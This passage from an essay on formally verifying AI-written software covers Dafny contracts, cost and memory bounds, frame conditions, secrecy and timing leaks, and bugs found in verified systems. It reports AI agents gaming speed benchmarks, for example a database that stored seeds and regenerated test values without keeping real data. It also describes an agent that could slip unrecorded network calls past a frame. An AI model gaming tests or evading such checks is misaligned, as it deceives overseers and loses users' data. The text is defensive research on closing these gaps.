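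A more precise contract doesn't help. In Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, a person writes only specifications, and a model must prove that each one allows exactly one output per input before it supplies the code. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each implemented the same three programs and then got one round to make them faster. These are some of the running times in seconds:

| Test | Claude, first version | Claude, optimised | GPT-6 Astra, first version | GPT-6 Astra, optimised |
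|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | Over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | Crashed | 25.63 |
| Interpreter, a billion steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

Dafny verified every version, including the one that crashed. The optimised Sudoku solvers differ by a factor of more than 350. GPT-6 Astra's work took 33 minutes and would have cost about $47, while Claude's took 21 hours and would have cost $1,026. The gap may therefore reflect effort more than ability. Henniger and colleagues don't know whether GPT-6 Astra would have caught up if given the same budget.

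The crash was a stack overflow. A computer keeps a record of every unfinished call in a limited area of memory called the stack. Dafny's proofs don't account for that limit, so a program with a valid termination proof can still crash if its calls nest too deeply.

Henniger and colleagues also warn that a model could deliberately write code that is very slow on a few inputs, which an attacker could use to overload a server. They want future versions of the language to include simple ways to specify performance.

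### Putting cost into the contract

Programmers can already add a cost limit by counting steps in a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof and disappears when the program is compiled:

```dafny
method Fast(n: nat) returns (r: nat, ghost steps: nat)
  ensures r == Fib(n)
  ensures steps <= n
```

The body starts `steps` at 0 and adds 1 on every pass, and the extra invariant `steps == i` proves the bound.

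Some bounds take more thought. `FastPower`, the method that computes powers by repeated squaring, halves `e` on every pass, rounding down. If $k$ is the number of passes so far, the invariant is

$$e \cdot 2^k \le n$$

Before the last pass, $e$ is at least 1 and $k$ is one less than the total, so

$$2^{\text{passes} - 1} \le n, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \text{passes} \le \log_2 n + 1$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, that allows at most 10 passes. Without such a proof, a reader has to trust the programmer. In mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, Claude wrote the same algorithm in SPARK with a proof that the result is correct. A comment in the interface also states that the function needs "O(log Exp) multiplications", meaning a number proportional to the logarithm of the exponent, but the prover ignores comments. The program's termination measure shows only that the exponent shrinks.

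A serious weakness of step counters is that the author decides what to count. A version of `Fast` that sets `steps` to 0 and then runs `r := Fib(n)` satisfies the new contract while making 331,160,281 uncounted calls for `n` = 40. A reviewer who reads only the contract would miss those calls.

Lean has a similar counter. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a planned library of computer science in Lean, pairs each result with a time, adds the times of consecutive computations, and lets the programmer mark each operation to count. Its example is a proof that merge sort, which sorts two halves of a list and then merges them, sorts $n$ items in at most $n \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ comparisons, or 10,000 for 1,000 items. The count excludes the time spent splitting and copying lists. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a user can misplace the marks, and that the method can't directly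 prove that no faster algorithm exists.

#### Costs that a tool calculates

The safer option is to have a program assign the costs. Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, gives every instruction a weight and combines the weights by fixed rules. Costs add up when one piece of code follows another, and a choice between two branches costs as much as the test plus the more expensive branch. For a loop that makes at most $N$ passes:

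$$\text{cost of loop} \le N \cdot (\text{test} + \text{body}) + \text{test}$$

A tool finds the limit $N$ and writes a certificate to justify it. A small checker, which Dall'Olio proved correct in Lean, then validates the certificate using only integer arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the tool, as with AI-written proofs.

The rules can greatly overestimate the number of steps. Suppose a loop handles $n$ items and an inner loop clears a backlog that is usually short but once contains $n$ entries. Multiplying the two worst cases gives about $n^2$ steps, even if the inner loop takes at most $n$ steps in total. Amortised analysis can correct for this by spreading a rare long step over many short ones, but Dall'Olio doesn't do so across nested loops.

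A type system can track resource use instead, by including a function's budget in its type along with the kind of value it returns. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025) develops such a system and partially implements it in Lean. The implementation also estimates practical resource use from the size and nesting of the code after Lean has processed it, and warns the programmer if the estimate grows, but no proof connects this estimate to the formal budget.

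#### Memory

The ghost-variable method also works for memory. The counter goes up when the program reserves memory and down when it releases some, and the contract limits the highest value it reaches. For the stack, the limit is the greatest depth of nested calls multiplied by the space each call takes. `Slow` uses little stack space, since it never has more than 40 calls open at once for `n` = 40. The space per call depends on the compiler, though, so a proof about source code can limit the depth but not the number of bytes. In languages such as Dafny and Java, a garbage collector may free memory well after the program stops using it, so actual use can be well above the proved figure.

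#### From steps to seconds

Steps don't all take the same time. Dafny's integers can be any size, and the millionth Fibonacci number has about 694,000 binary digits, so one addition near the end of the loop handles roughly 87 kilobytes. The bound `steps <= n` counts it the same as adding 1 and 1. Reading from main memory can also take around a hundred times as long as reading from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. A bound in seconds has to allow for the slow case or model the cache. Dall'Olio's weights are supposed to be upper limits for a particular machine, but the framework doesn't analyse the processor. Dall'Olio also cites earlier work that added a verified estimate of worst-case running time to CompCert, the hand-verified C compiler. Even an exact upper bound wouldn't stop a program from leaking secrets through small differences in its running time.

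### Models that prove running times

Language models can both design an algorithm and prove its running time. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) asked models to find the best item in a huge set when the only information comes from an oracle, a function that returns the score of any item submitted to it. The baseline tries items at random, and the number of queries it needs grows like $2^n$. The model proposes a better method, defines it in Lean and proves a bound on the expected number of queries.

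The proof uses a probabilistic version of the termination measure. A random search sometimes moves away from its goal, so its distance from the goal doesn't fall at every step. If the distance starts at $Z_0$ and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average, then under suitable conditions the expected time $T$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{Z_0}{\varepsilon}$$

The hard part is finding a distance with this property. Lehre's system splits the work into stages, and Lean rejects flawed designs, such as those that ignore the scores, before the model attempts a proof.

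Frontier models finished with a bound that Lean had checked in 12 of 15 runs across eight kinds of problem. On one problem, the new algorithm needs a number of queries that grows like $n^2$, while a standard method that makes random changes to a single candidate needs exponentially many. When Lehre removed the stages and asked for an algorithm and proof together, the models copied the random baseline or left the proof unfinished.

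These theorems measure time by the number of queries and leave out any calculation between queries. Only 9 of the 15 runs produced a polynomial bound, one that grows like a fixed power of $n$, without relying on uncounted calculation done in advance. A reviewer who sees "expected time $O(n^2)$" in such a theorem therefore also has to read the definition of time.

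## Side effects and leaks of secret information

A function can return the right answer quickly and still do harm. It might overwrite data that another part of the program needs, or help an outsider work out a password. Any change a function makes apart from returning its result is a side effect. This Dafny method adds money to one account in a bank:

```dafny
class Account { var balance: int }

method Deposit(bank: set<Account>, a: Account, amount: nat)
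  requires a in bank
  modifies bank
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) + amount
{
  a.balance := a.balance + amount;
  forall b | b in bank && b != a { b.balance := 0; }
}
```

The last line of the body empties every other account, and Dafny verifies the method anyway. The line `modifies bank` lets the method change every account in the set, and the postcondition covers only one of them.

### Frame conditions

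A frame condition is the part of a contract that limits which existing data a function may change or depend on. Replacing `modifies bank` with `modifies a` repairs the example. Dafny then rejects the line that empties the accounts, and any code that calls `Deposit` can rely on all other data staying the same. If a method really has to change several accounts, a postcondition must cover the rest:

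```dafny
  ensures forall b :: b in bank && b != a ==> b.balance == old(b.balance)
```

A Dafny method can change an existing object only if its `modifies` clause allows it. Leaving the clause out is therefore safe, but making it too broad can permit unintended changes. Dafny functions, which specifications use, have a similar `reads` clause that lists the only objects that can affect the result. The verifier reports an error when code goes outside the set of objects these clauses allow, called its frame, but not when the frame is too broad. In *Re:Form* (2025), a study of Dafny programs written by language models, weak specifications were the main cause of failure and frame violations were one of the minor causes.

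In Verus, Rust's ownership rules normally let a function change a caller's value only if the parameter's type includes `&mut`, which marks a reference that permits changes. The caller then knows only what the postcondition guarantees about that value, so a function that received the whole bank as `&mut` could have the same flaw as `Deposit`. In Lean, an ordinary function can only compute a result from its arguments, and one that acts on the outside world must have `IO` in its type. However, `IO` doesn't distinguish printing a line from deleting every file on the disk.

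C programs need an extra kind of frame condition because two pointers can refer to the same memory. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, give the example of a function that reads two numbers from `buf` and stores their sum where the pointer `eaten` leads. An AI-written contract required both pointers to be valid and allowed the function to change only `*eaten`, the value at that location. Frama-C proved the contract in full. With 3 and 5 in `buf`, the function behaves like this:

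| Step | `eaten` points elsewhere | `eaten` points to `buf[1]` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | `buf` is [3, 5] | `buf` is [3, 5] |
| Copy `buf[0]` to `*eaten` | `buf` is [3, 5], `*eaten` is 3 | `buf` is [3, 3] |
| Add `buf[1]` to `*eaten` | `*eaten` is 8 | `*eaten` is 6 |

The contract needs a precondition that the two memory regions don't overlap. If the postcondition had required the sum, Frama-C couldn't have proved it for overlapping pointers, which would have exposed the omission. Rust's compiler rejects a call like the one in the last column.

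Such omissions are common. Preguss, the AI system that wrote this contract, produced frame conditions without errors for only 28 of 84 functions from real C software, although Frama-C proved 94% of the conditions it generated from Preguss's contracts. Zhou and colleagues used a conventional program analysis to find which memory each function touches, turned the result into fixed clauses, and told the model to build the rest of the contract around them. This succeeded for 78 functions, compared with 54 when they used the analysis without the fixed clauses. Their check accepts frames that are needlessly strict, so some of the 78 contracts may forbid harmless calls.

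### Files, networks and printing

A verifier reasons about the program's own memory. Files and networks lie outside it, so they enter a proof only through an interface that someone declares. A simple one for a network might be:

```dafny
class Network {
  ghost var sent: seq<string>
  method {:extern} Send(m: string)
    modifies this
    ensures sent == old(sent) + [m]
}
```

The ghost variable `sent` records every message sent so far. A method that calls `Send` on an existing network must list the network object in its `modifies` clause, and so must every method that calls that method. A contract can then require that `net.sent` grow by exactly one receipt. IronFleet's proofs use a similar record of network traffic.

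Dafny assumes that the contract of `Send` is correct, as it does for all `extern` code. The proof would still succeed if the real code also sent a copy of each message to a stranger. The frame also covers only messages sent through `Send`. An AI agent that could declare a second `extern` method with no `modifies` line could send messages that never appear in `sent`, so a final check has to reject new declarations of this kind.

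By default, Dafny contracts don't restrict printing. A `print` statement needs no entry in the `modifies` clause, so a method that prints a customer's password to a log can meet its contract. An optional setting makes Dafny reject printing in any method that isn't marked as allowed to print.

A program's contract also doesn't cover the scripts around it. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a script to reproduce its speed measurements. The script changed a machine-wide setting, which reserved 24 GB of memory, and never changed it back. The paper's remedy is to compare the machine's settings before and after each run, which is in effect a frame condition tested by a script.

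### The database that stored no data

The same team had agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents worked in a loop that rewarded speed. After about a dozen rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster. This is the database mentioned earlier that passed its tests without storing data. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests.

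The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent noticed this and wrote a program that stored a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on request. The program returned the values the benchmark had written, but it would have lost a real customer's data immediately. In another run, an agent stored a single bit per key and made up the values on request, which was 37 times faster.

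Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, blame both the predictable test values and a missing requirement. They write that few people would think to state that a store must keep what its clients supply, and that they themselves hadn't. This seems too pessimistic about formal contracts, because the sample requirements that Liu and colleagues published do include a rule that a read returns the last value written. In simplified Dafny, with a ghost variable `store` that maps keys to values, the rule is:

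```dafny
method Put(k: int, v: string)
  modifies this
  ensures store == old(store)[k := v]

method Get(k: int) returns (v: string)
  requires k in store
  ensures v == store[k]
```

The agent's trick would fail verification. `Put` accepts any string, so a proof has to cover strings that no generator would produce. Running code can't read a ghost variable, so `Get` has to obtain the value from data that the program kept.

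These contracts still allow a store that keeps everything in memory and loses it when the power fails. Durability means that saved data survives a crash. The sample requirements have one rule about this: of two writes by the same thread, the later one may survive only if the earlier one does. Taken literally, a database that loses everything obeys it. The missing clause for `Put` is:

```dafny
  ensures Recover(disk) == store
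```

Here `disk` stands for the contents of the disk, and `Recover` computes the table that the database would load from it after a restart. The clause covers a crash after `Put` has returned, but a postcondition doesn't apply while the method is still running. Verified file systems therefore add a crash condition, which must hold at every moment during the call:

$$\mathit{Recover}(\mathit{disk}) \in \{\, \mathit{old}(\mathit{store}),\;\; \mathit{old}(\mathit{store})[k := v] \,\}$$

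A crash then leaves either the old table or the new one, never a mixture. The proof still relies on the disk having written the data when it reports a write as complete.

An agent rewarded for speed has an obvious reason to skip forced writes to disk. The PostgreSQL manual says that durability adds significant overhead and suggests turning these writes off where a site doesn't need durability.

### Noninterference

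Secrecy needs a different kind of clause. Suppose a program takes a public input $p$ and a secret $s$, and let $O(p, s)$ be everything an outsider can observe when it runs, such as its replies. Noninterference requires that the secret make no difference:

$$\forall p, s_1, s_2.\; O(p, s_1) = O(p, s_2)$$

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982, for systems in which the actions of one group of users should have no effect on what another group sees. The formula compares two runs, and an ordinary contract can't do that. Take three programs whose only input is a secret bit:

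| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 1 | 1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A contract applies to each input-output pair separately. If it accepts A, it permits output 0 for secret 0, and if it accepts B, it permits output 1 for secret 1. Program C produces only those two pairs, so any contract that accepts both harmless programs also accepts C. A contract that required output 0 every time would rule out C, but it would also rule out B.

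Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in 2008. Unlike an ordinary property, which is a condition on each run separately, a hyperproperty is a condition on the set of all of a program's runs. A limit on average response time over all runs is another example, since it can't be checked by looking at one run alone.

Noninterference is one of the easier hyperproperties to prove, because two runs are enough to reveal a violation. A tool can put two copies of the program's body in one method, rename the variables in the second copy, give both copies the same public input and different secrets, and assert at the end that the outputs are equal. This turns a statement about two runs into an assertion about one run of a larger program, which Dafny or any similar verifier can check. Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk called the method self-composition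 in 2004. It works best if the two copies go through their loops in step, because the invariant can be as simple as "both counters are equal". If one copy runs after the other, the verifier may need invariants that describe exactly what each loop computes.

Calling a Dafny method twice usually won't prove noninterference, because Dafny uses only the method's contract at each call. A Dafny lemma about a function, or a Lean theorem, can state noninterference directly by referring to the function twice.

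### Guessing a password one letter at a time

An outsider may also observe how long a program takes. This method compares a guess with a secret password of the same length:

```dafny
method Check(secret: string, guess: string) returns (ok: bool)
  requires |secret| == |guess|
  ensures ok == (secret == guess)
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < |secret|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |secret|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> secret[k] == guess[k]
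  {
    if secret[i] != guess[i] { return false; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return true;
}
```

The contract fixes the answer for every input, so by the standards of functional correctness it is perfect. But the loop stops at the first wrong letter. If the password is "seahorse":

| Guess | Letters compared | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| aaaaaaaa | 1 | false |
| raaaaaaa | 1 | false |
| saaaaaaa | 2 | false |
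| seaaaaaa | 4 | false |

An attacker tries each of the 26 letters in the first position and keeps the one that takes longest, then moves on to the second. For the last letter, the answer itself is enough. For eight lowercase letters this takes at most

$$26 \times 8 = 208$$

guesses, compared with

$$26^8 = 208{,}827{,}064{,}576$$

possible passwords, about 209 billion. Real timings are noisy, so the attacker may have to repeat each guess many times, but even a thousand repeats of each would take only 208,000 attempts.

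Strict noninterference is too strong here, because any useful password check reveals whether the guess was right. The requirement has to allow that one fact and nothing more. If $T(s, g)$ is what the attacker can measure for secret $s$ and guess $g$:

$$\forall g, s_1, s_2.\; (s_1 = g \Leftrightarrow s_2 = g) \Rightarrow T(s_1, g) = T(s_2, g)$$

`Check` violates this. The guess "saaaaaaa" is wrong for both "seahorse" and "tortoise", but the method compares two letters for "seahorse" and one for "tortoise".

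The usual repair is to look at every letter regardless. In C:

```c
unsigned char diff = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
    diff |= secret[i] ^ guess[i];
return diff == 0;
```

The operator `^` gives 0 only if the two letters are equal, and `|=` keeps any difference found so far. The loop always makes eight passes. Programmers call such code constant-time, although its running time may depend on public facts such as the length of a message. No branch or memory address in constant-time code may depend on a secret. Some processors also take longer to divide some numbers than others, so the code must not use secrets in divisions.

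To prove that a program is constant-time, a tool extends it with a list that records the direction of each branch and the address of each memory access. The tool then compares two copies of the program to show that their lists match whenever their public inputs do. De Moura gives the hypothetical case of an AI-rewritten library for secure web connections, in which one condition depends on bits of the key. The library passes all the tests and reviewers miss the flaw, but a constant-time proof would fail.

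#### How a compiler can undo the repair

A compiler has to preserve a program's results but not its timing, so it may replace the loop above with one that stops early. In 2024 a researcher showed that the Clang compiler had introduced a branch on a secret bit into the reference code for Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, even though the source line was written to avoid branches. The attack, Clangover, recovered a whole key in under ten minutes by timing the program. A proof that source code is constant-time is therefore not enough. Developers can prove the property for the compiled code, or use a compiler proven to keep constant-time code constant-time. Barthe and colleagues published such a version of CompCert in 2020. The Signal proofs cover compiled code but not timing.

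A program can leak secrets through the size of its output as well as its running time. Lorica points out that a verified compression library might preserve data perfectly and still have security holes. In the 2012 CRIME attack, an attacker made a victim's browser send guesses alongside a secret login token. The browser compressed each message before encrypting it, and because compression shortens repeated text, a correct guess made the encrypted message slightly shorter. A proof that decompression restores the original data, like the one for lean-zip, doesn't prevent this.

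### Why refinement can lose secrecy

Refinement carries any property of single runs from a simple program down to a detailed one, as in seL4. Secrecy can get lost on the way because it concerns the whole set of runs. Suppose the specification of a method that knows a secret digit is "return any digit from 0 to 9". Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an outsider learns nothing from them:

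| Secret | Outputs the specification permits | Output of the detailed program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 to 9 | 7 |

The detailed program returns the secret. The specification permits each of its outputs, so the refinement proof succeeds. A more realistic example is a specification that lets a new block of memory contain anything. A program that returns a block with another user's password still in it satisfies this specification.

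The seL4 team dealt with this in a separate proof about information flow, published in 2013. They used a form of noninterference that refinement does preserve, which required replacing free choices in the abstract specification with definite ones. Otherwise, a kernel could have met the specification while passing information from one user's programs to another's through its choice of which thread to run. The theorem doesn't cover timing leaks.

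Proving that new code is equivalent to a reference program can also miss a leak. Suppose the reference in the optimisation experiments by Ye and colleagues had been the constant-time password check. A version that stops at the first wrong letter returns the same results, so the equivalence proof would be valid and the benchmark would show a speedup, but the password would be open to the attack above. A team that optimises code this way must also require the agent to prove the timing condition.

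### Default clauses and house-wide policies

A reviewer may notice a frame condition that is too broad, because they can see `modifies bank` and ask why a deposit needs the whole bank. A missing clause about crashes or timing is harder to notice because there is no text to question. Someone found the cause of the six-fold speedup because they distrusted the number and read the code, which a contract is supposed to make unnecessary. Reading code isn't reliable either. In another of the stores that Liu and colleagues examined, a read could return a half-written value about three times in 675 million, and ten audits of the code missed the flaw before an automatic test found it.

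Adding reviewers may not help much if they all start from the same document. Krentsel and colleagues observe that the description "put and get values" leaves out surviving a crash, and that people or agents who check the code against that description will probably overlook this too. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) proposes that an AI system that turns instructions into rules should have to report any assumptions it added and any ambiguities it left open, so that experts can focus on those. This would help with assumptions the system can identify, but not with requirements nobody thought of.

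An alternative to writing each contract from scratch is a library of reviewed clauses, which Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose for data systems in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*. They had spent $50 on an agent-built store that was fast but lost updates, because the agent had exploited loose wording about consistency. With the library, a person would list the operations a database needs and pick a consistency model, such as linearizability, under which each operation appears to happen at a single moment between its start and its end. An AI system would then assemble the contract in Verus from the library's clauses. People would need to review each clause only once, and the library could also include clauses such as the one for durability. The library is still a plan, and the person would have to pick the right options.

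Liu and colleagues add defaults in response to failures. When they asked for a store with an 8 GB memory budget, the agent's program filled all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds. They added a field for spare room to the specification, and the same agent then left about 15% free. They also have an AI auditor write a new test whenever it finds a trick, and suggest reusing these tests in later projects after human review. This method produces a test for a trick only after the trick has appeared once, and Krentsel and colleagues consider it an open problem how to get from repairing one case to a general rule.

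Some research languages let a programmer attach a secrecy policy to data instead of to each function. The programmer labels a value, such as a password, as secret where it enters the program. The compiler then rejects any code that could let the value influence a public output, including code that an AI system adds later. The label takes one line, however many functions handle the value.

Other policies work from outside the program. Krentsel and colleagues recommend running AI-written code with as few permissions as possible and no network access unless someone grants it. Without network access, a program can't send a password over the network, even if its contract doesn't forbid it. They also suggest monitors that run alongside the program, such as one that checks whether a database returns the values that clients wrote.

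Any default will be wrong for some programs. A cache is supposed to lose its contents when the machine restarts, and a password check has to reveal whether the guess was right. Each would need an explicit exception, such as a line that permits `Check` to reveal its answer. A reviewer can read that line and judge it, but has nothing to read if nobody thought to write the clause.

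## What the proof assumes about the code, the compiler and the machine

A contract can include every clause its readers want, and the program can still fail when someone runs it. The proof depends on a compiler, a processor and other things that the verifier doesn't check. Together with the specification, these make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything. When a user runs the verified `Largest` on [5, 3, 7] and gets 7, the answer depends on all of these layers:

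| Layer | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Formal model of the program | The code behaves the way the verifier's description of it does |
| Library contracts | Code from elsewhere keeps the promises declared for it |
| Verifier | It accepts only valid proofs |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code means |
| Runtime | Built-in routines, such as those that reserve memory, work |
| Operating system | Files, networks and memory behave as expected |
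| Hardware | The processor carries out each instruction correctly |

This list takes for granted that the proof is complete, with no steps skipped through `assume` or `sorry`.

### AI-written models of real systems

For a program in Dafny, Verus or Lean, the verifier works from the program's own text. Most software is written in other languages, so someone first has to write a formal model of it in a language the verifier can handle. Tolmach and Klaus point out that if Claude reads a TypeScript program and writes a Lean version, the result is Claude's interpretation of the program. The Lean version may leave out an error path, and proofs about that version will still succeed.

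*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI systems write such models. It covers eleven real systems, from a 175-line distributed queue to 5,360 lines of election code in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of computers. For each one, the AI reads the code and writes a model in TLA+. Automatic tests then check the model's syntax, run it to see whether it produces errors, compare it with the real system, and check it against invariants that experts wrote.

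The comparison uses recordings of the real system. Extra logging statements capture the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. In the simplest case, where each action has one possible result, the model passes if

$$\mathit{next}(\mathit{before}, \mathit{action}) = \mathit{after}$$

where $\mathit{next}$ is the model's rule for getting from one state to the next. The benchmark team reported new results in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*. Leading language models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on the invariants. The team had earlier asked Claude to model the code in Etcd, a database, that implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data on several computers in agreement. The result passed the syntax check and ran without errors, but it was essentially the model printed in the appendix of the original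 Raft paper. It had very little to do with Etcd.

Claude Sonnet's model of the ZooKeeper election had a more specific mistake. Each ZooKeeper server stores the latest vote from every other server, and a new vote overwrites the old one. The model added each vote to a set:

| Event | Votes stored in ZooKeeper | Votes stored in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Server 2 votes for server 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
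| Server 2 changes its vote to server 3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 and 2 → 3 |

Elections depend on counting votes, so the model can reach states that real servers never do. The model also leaves out states that real servers pass through in every election. When a message arrives from a later round, a real server catches up to that round and then processes the message, whereas the model ignores it. Missing states are the greater danger in a safety proof, because the proof can succeed simply because the model never enters the state where the code goes wrong. Extra states may make a proof fail even though the code is correct.

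#### Comparing models with recorded runs

Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, extended the benchmark to models written in JavaScript. Four versions of Claude each modelled a spinlock, a lock that a waiting thread keeps trying until it is free. All four models passed every test except the comparison with 28 recorded steps:

| Author of the model | Recorded steps reproduced | Steps reproduced, of the 22 that change the lock |
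|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 19 |
| Fable 5 | 14 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

Haiku's model satisfied the invariants only because it never left its starting state. It also matched the six recorded steps in which the real lock did not change state.

Fable's model passed the invariant that two threads never hold the lock at once, but it did not release the lock in any of the 11 recorded releases. The release worked when the model ran from its own starting state, but it depended on an extra variable that the recordings didn't include. When Dubray asked for a single function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, all 40 models of the spinlock and a small lock service passed every test.

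Etcd's Raft code was much harder. None of 20 models in the simpler format passed everything. Most got the voting rule wrong, for instance by refusing a vote that the real server grants. Four of Fable's five models reproduced all 97 recorded steps but broke an invariant. A Raft leader regularly sends the other servers the number of log entries that are final, and these models accepted any number, even one greater than the length of the server's own log. One model included a comment correctly stating that a correct leader never sends such a number, but the test tried every possible message, and the real code guards against this one. The recordings could not have exposed the mistake because they contained no invalid messages.

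After one round of feedback on the failures, 6 of the 20 models passed. Three of Sonnet's five rewrites were much worse than the originals, with one falling from 95 correct steps to 59, so a repaired model needs the full set of tests again.

AI agents that can run tools do better than these single answers. The benchmark's team reports that its agent Specula now gets full marks for agreement and invariants on all current tasks. That may not carry over to other software. A review on a distributed-systems blog, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), notes that five of the seven distributed systems in the benchmark are variations on electing a leader or reaching agreement. Recordings also test only the behavior they capture. In one run, a lock operation got no score because the recorded program had never used it.

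### Connecting the model to the code

A more reliable way to model the code is to have a conventional program translate it by fixed rules, based on a formal definition of what each construct in the language means. Aeneas does this from Rust to Lean. Tolmach and Klaus point out that correcting a mistake in a rule fixes every translation that uses the rule, while a mistake by a language model has to be found again in each output. The translator becomes part of the trusted base, but a team can prove it correct once, construct by construct, as the CompCert developers did for their C compiler.

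Differential testing, which Cedar's developers run every day to compare the outputs of the model and the code, takes less work than a proof. But it requires an executable model, and agreement on many inputs doesn't prove that the two always agree.

Differential testing also misses mistakes that both sides share. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes how Claude agents audited the payment software of Dubray's restaurant. The tests used an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's online service. One query to the company's own test system returned data in a different format from the emulator's, which meant that a whole set of recovery steps could never run against the real service. The code and the emulator contained the same mistake about the format, so no number of tests with the emulator would have found it.

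### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on where verified software fails is still *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet's replication library and in two systems verified in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The two were Verdi, which uses Raft to keep copies of a service on several machines, and Chapar, a key-value store.

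| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems described 12 bugs in the equivalent part.

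Most of the 16 bugs came from a wrong assumption about something outside the proof. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from a network connection returns a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Verdi also deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program used a protocol that can deliver a message twice. If a client stored "NA" under a key and then "Request", a late second copy of the first message changed the value back to "NA". Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model describes. That is true, but it is little help to users whose networks behave differently.

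Three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. The project's build script ran Dafny on each file and looked for the line that reports the number of errors. If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed "0 errors" followed by a message about the crash, but the script read only the first line and so accepted any program, even one that asserted `false`. The copy of Z3 that came with IronFleet did crash, because it was packaged with incompatible libraries.

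The specification bugs didn't harm the running programs but would have hidden future mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a duplicated request could take effect twice, and the program still verified. The developers confirmed that the specification didn't rule this out, but disagreed that it should have. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of libcrux, a verified encryption library. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with libcrux's developer at the time.

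The faulty connecting code, specifications and scripts amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. A reviewer with limited time should probably start there. The study left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so it doesn't show that the rest of the base is safe. It also covered only three research prototypes.

Many of these assumptions take little effort to test. The researchers built a toolkit that duplicates network messages, interrupts disk writes and tests the verifier on programs it should reject. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

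### Fuzzing lean-zip

A similar pattern appeared in AI-written software in April 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, the verified compression library. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library 105 million times.

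They found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, in the routine that reserves memory for arrays. To store $n$ bytes, the routine reserves $24 + n$, because it also needs room for a header. A 64-bit processor discards anything above $2^{64} - 1$, so for the largest possible $n$ the sum wraps around:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \;\equiv\; 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read up to $2^{64}-1$ bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this bug, which affected every Lean program that read a file using a size an attacker could choose. Release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April.

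The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. If a header gave a size of several exabytes, the parser tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser.

The result for the compiled Lean code is good, but largely because of Lean's design, which normally prevents a program from reading outside an array whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. The fuzzers mostly looked for crashes and memory errors, so they tested the theorem about recovering the original data much less directly.

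### Flaws in the proof checker and compiler

Lean's kernel is small so that people can trust it, but it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on certain data types, which made it possible to prove anything. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after they received the report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the recommended tool, comparator, didn't protect against the flaw. The false proof also passed a week-old copy of an independent kernel, nanoda, because of a separate bug. An AI system at OpenAI then found more mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

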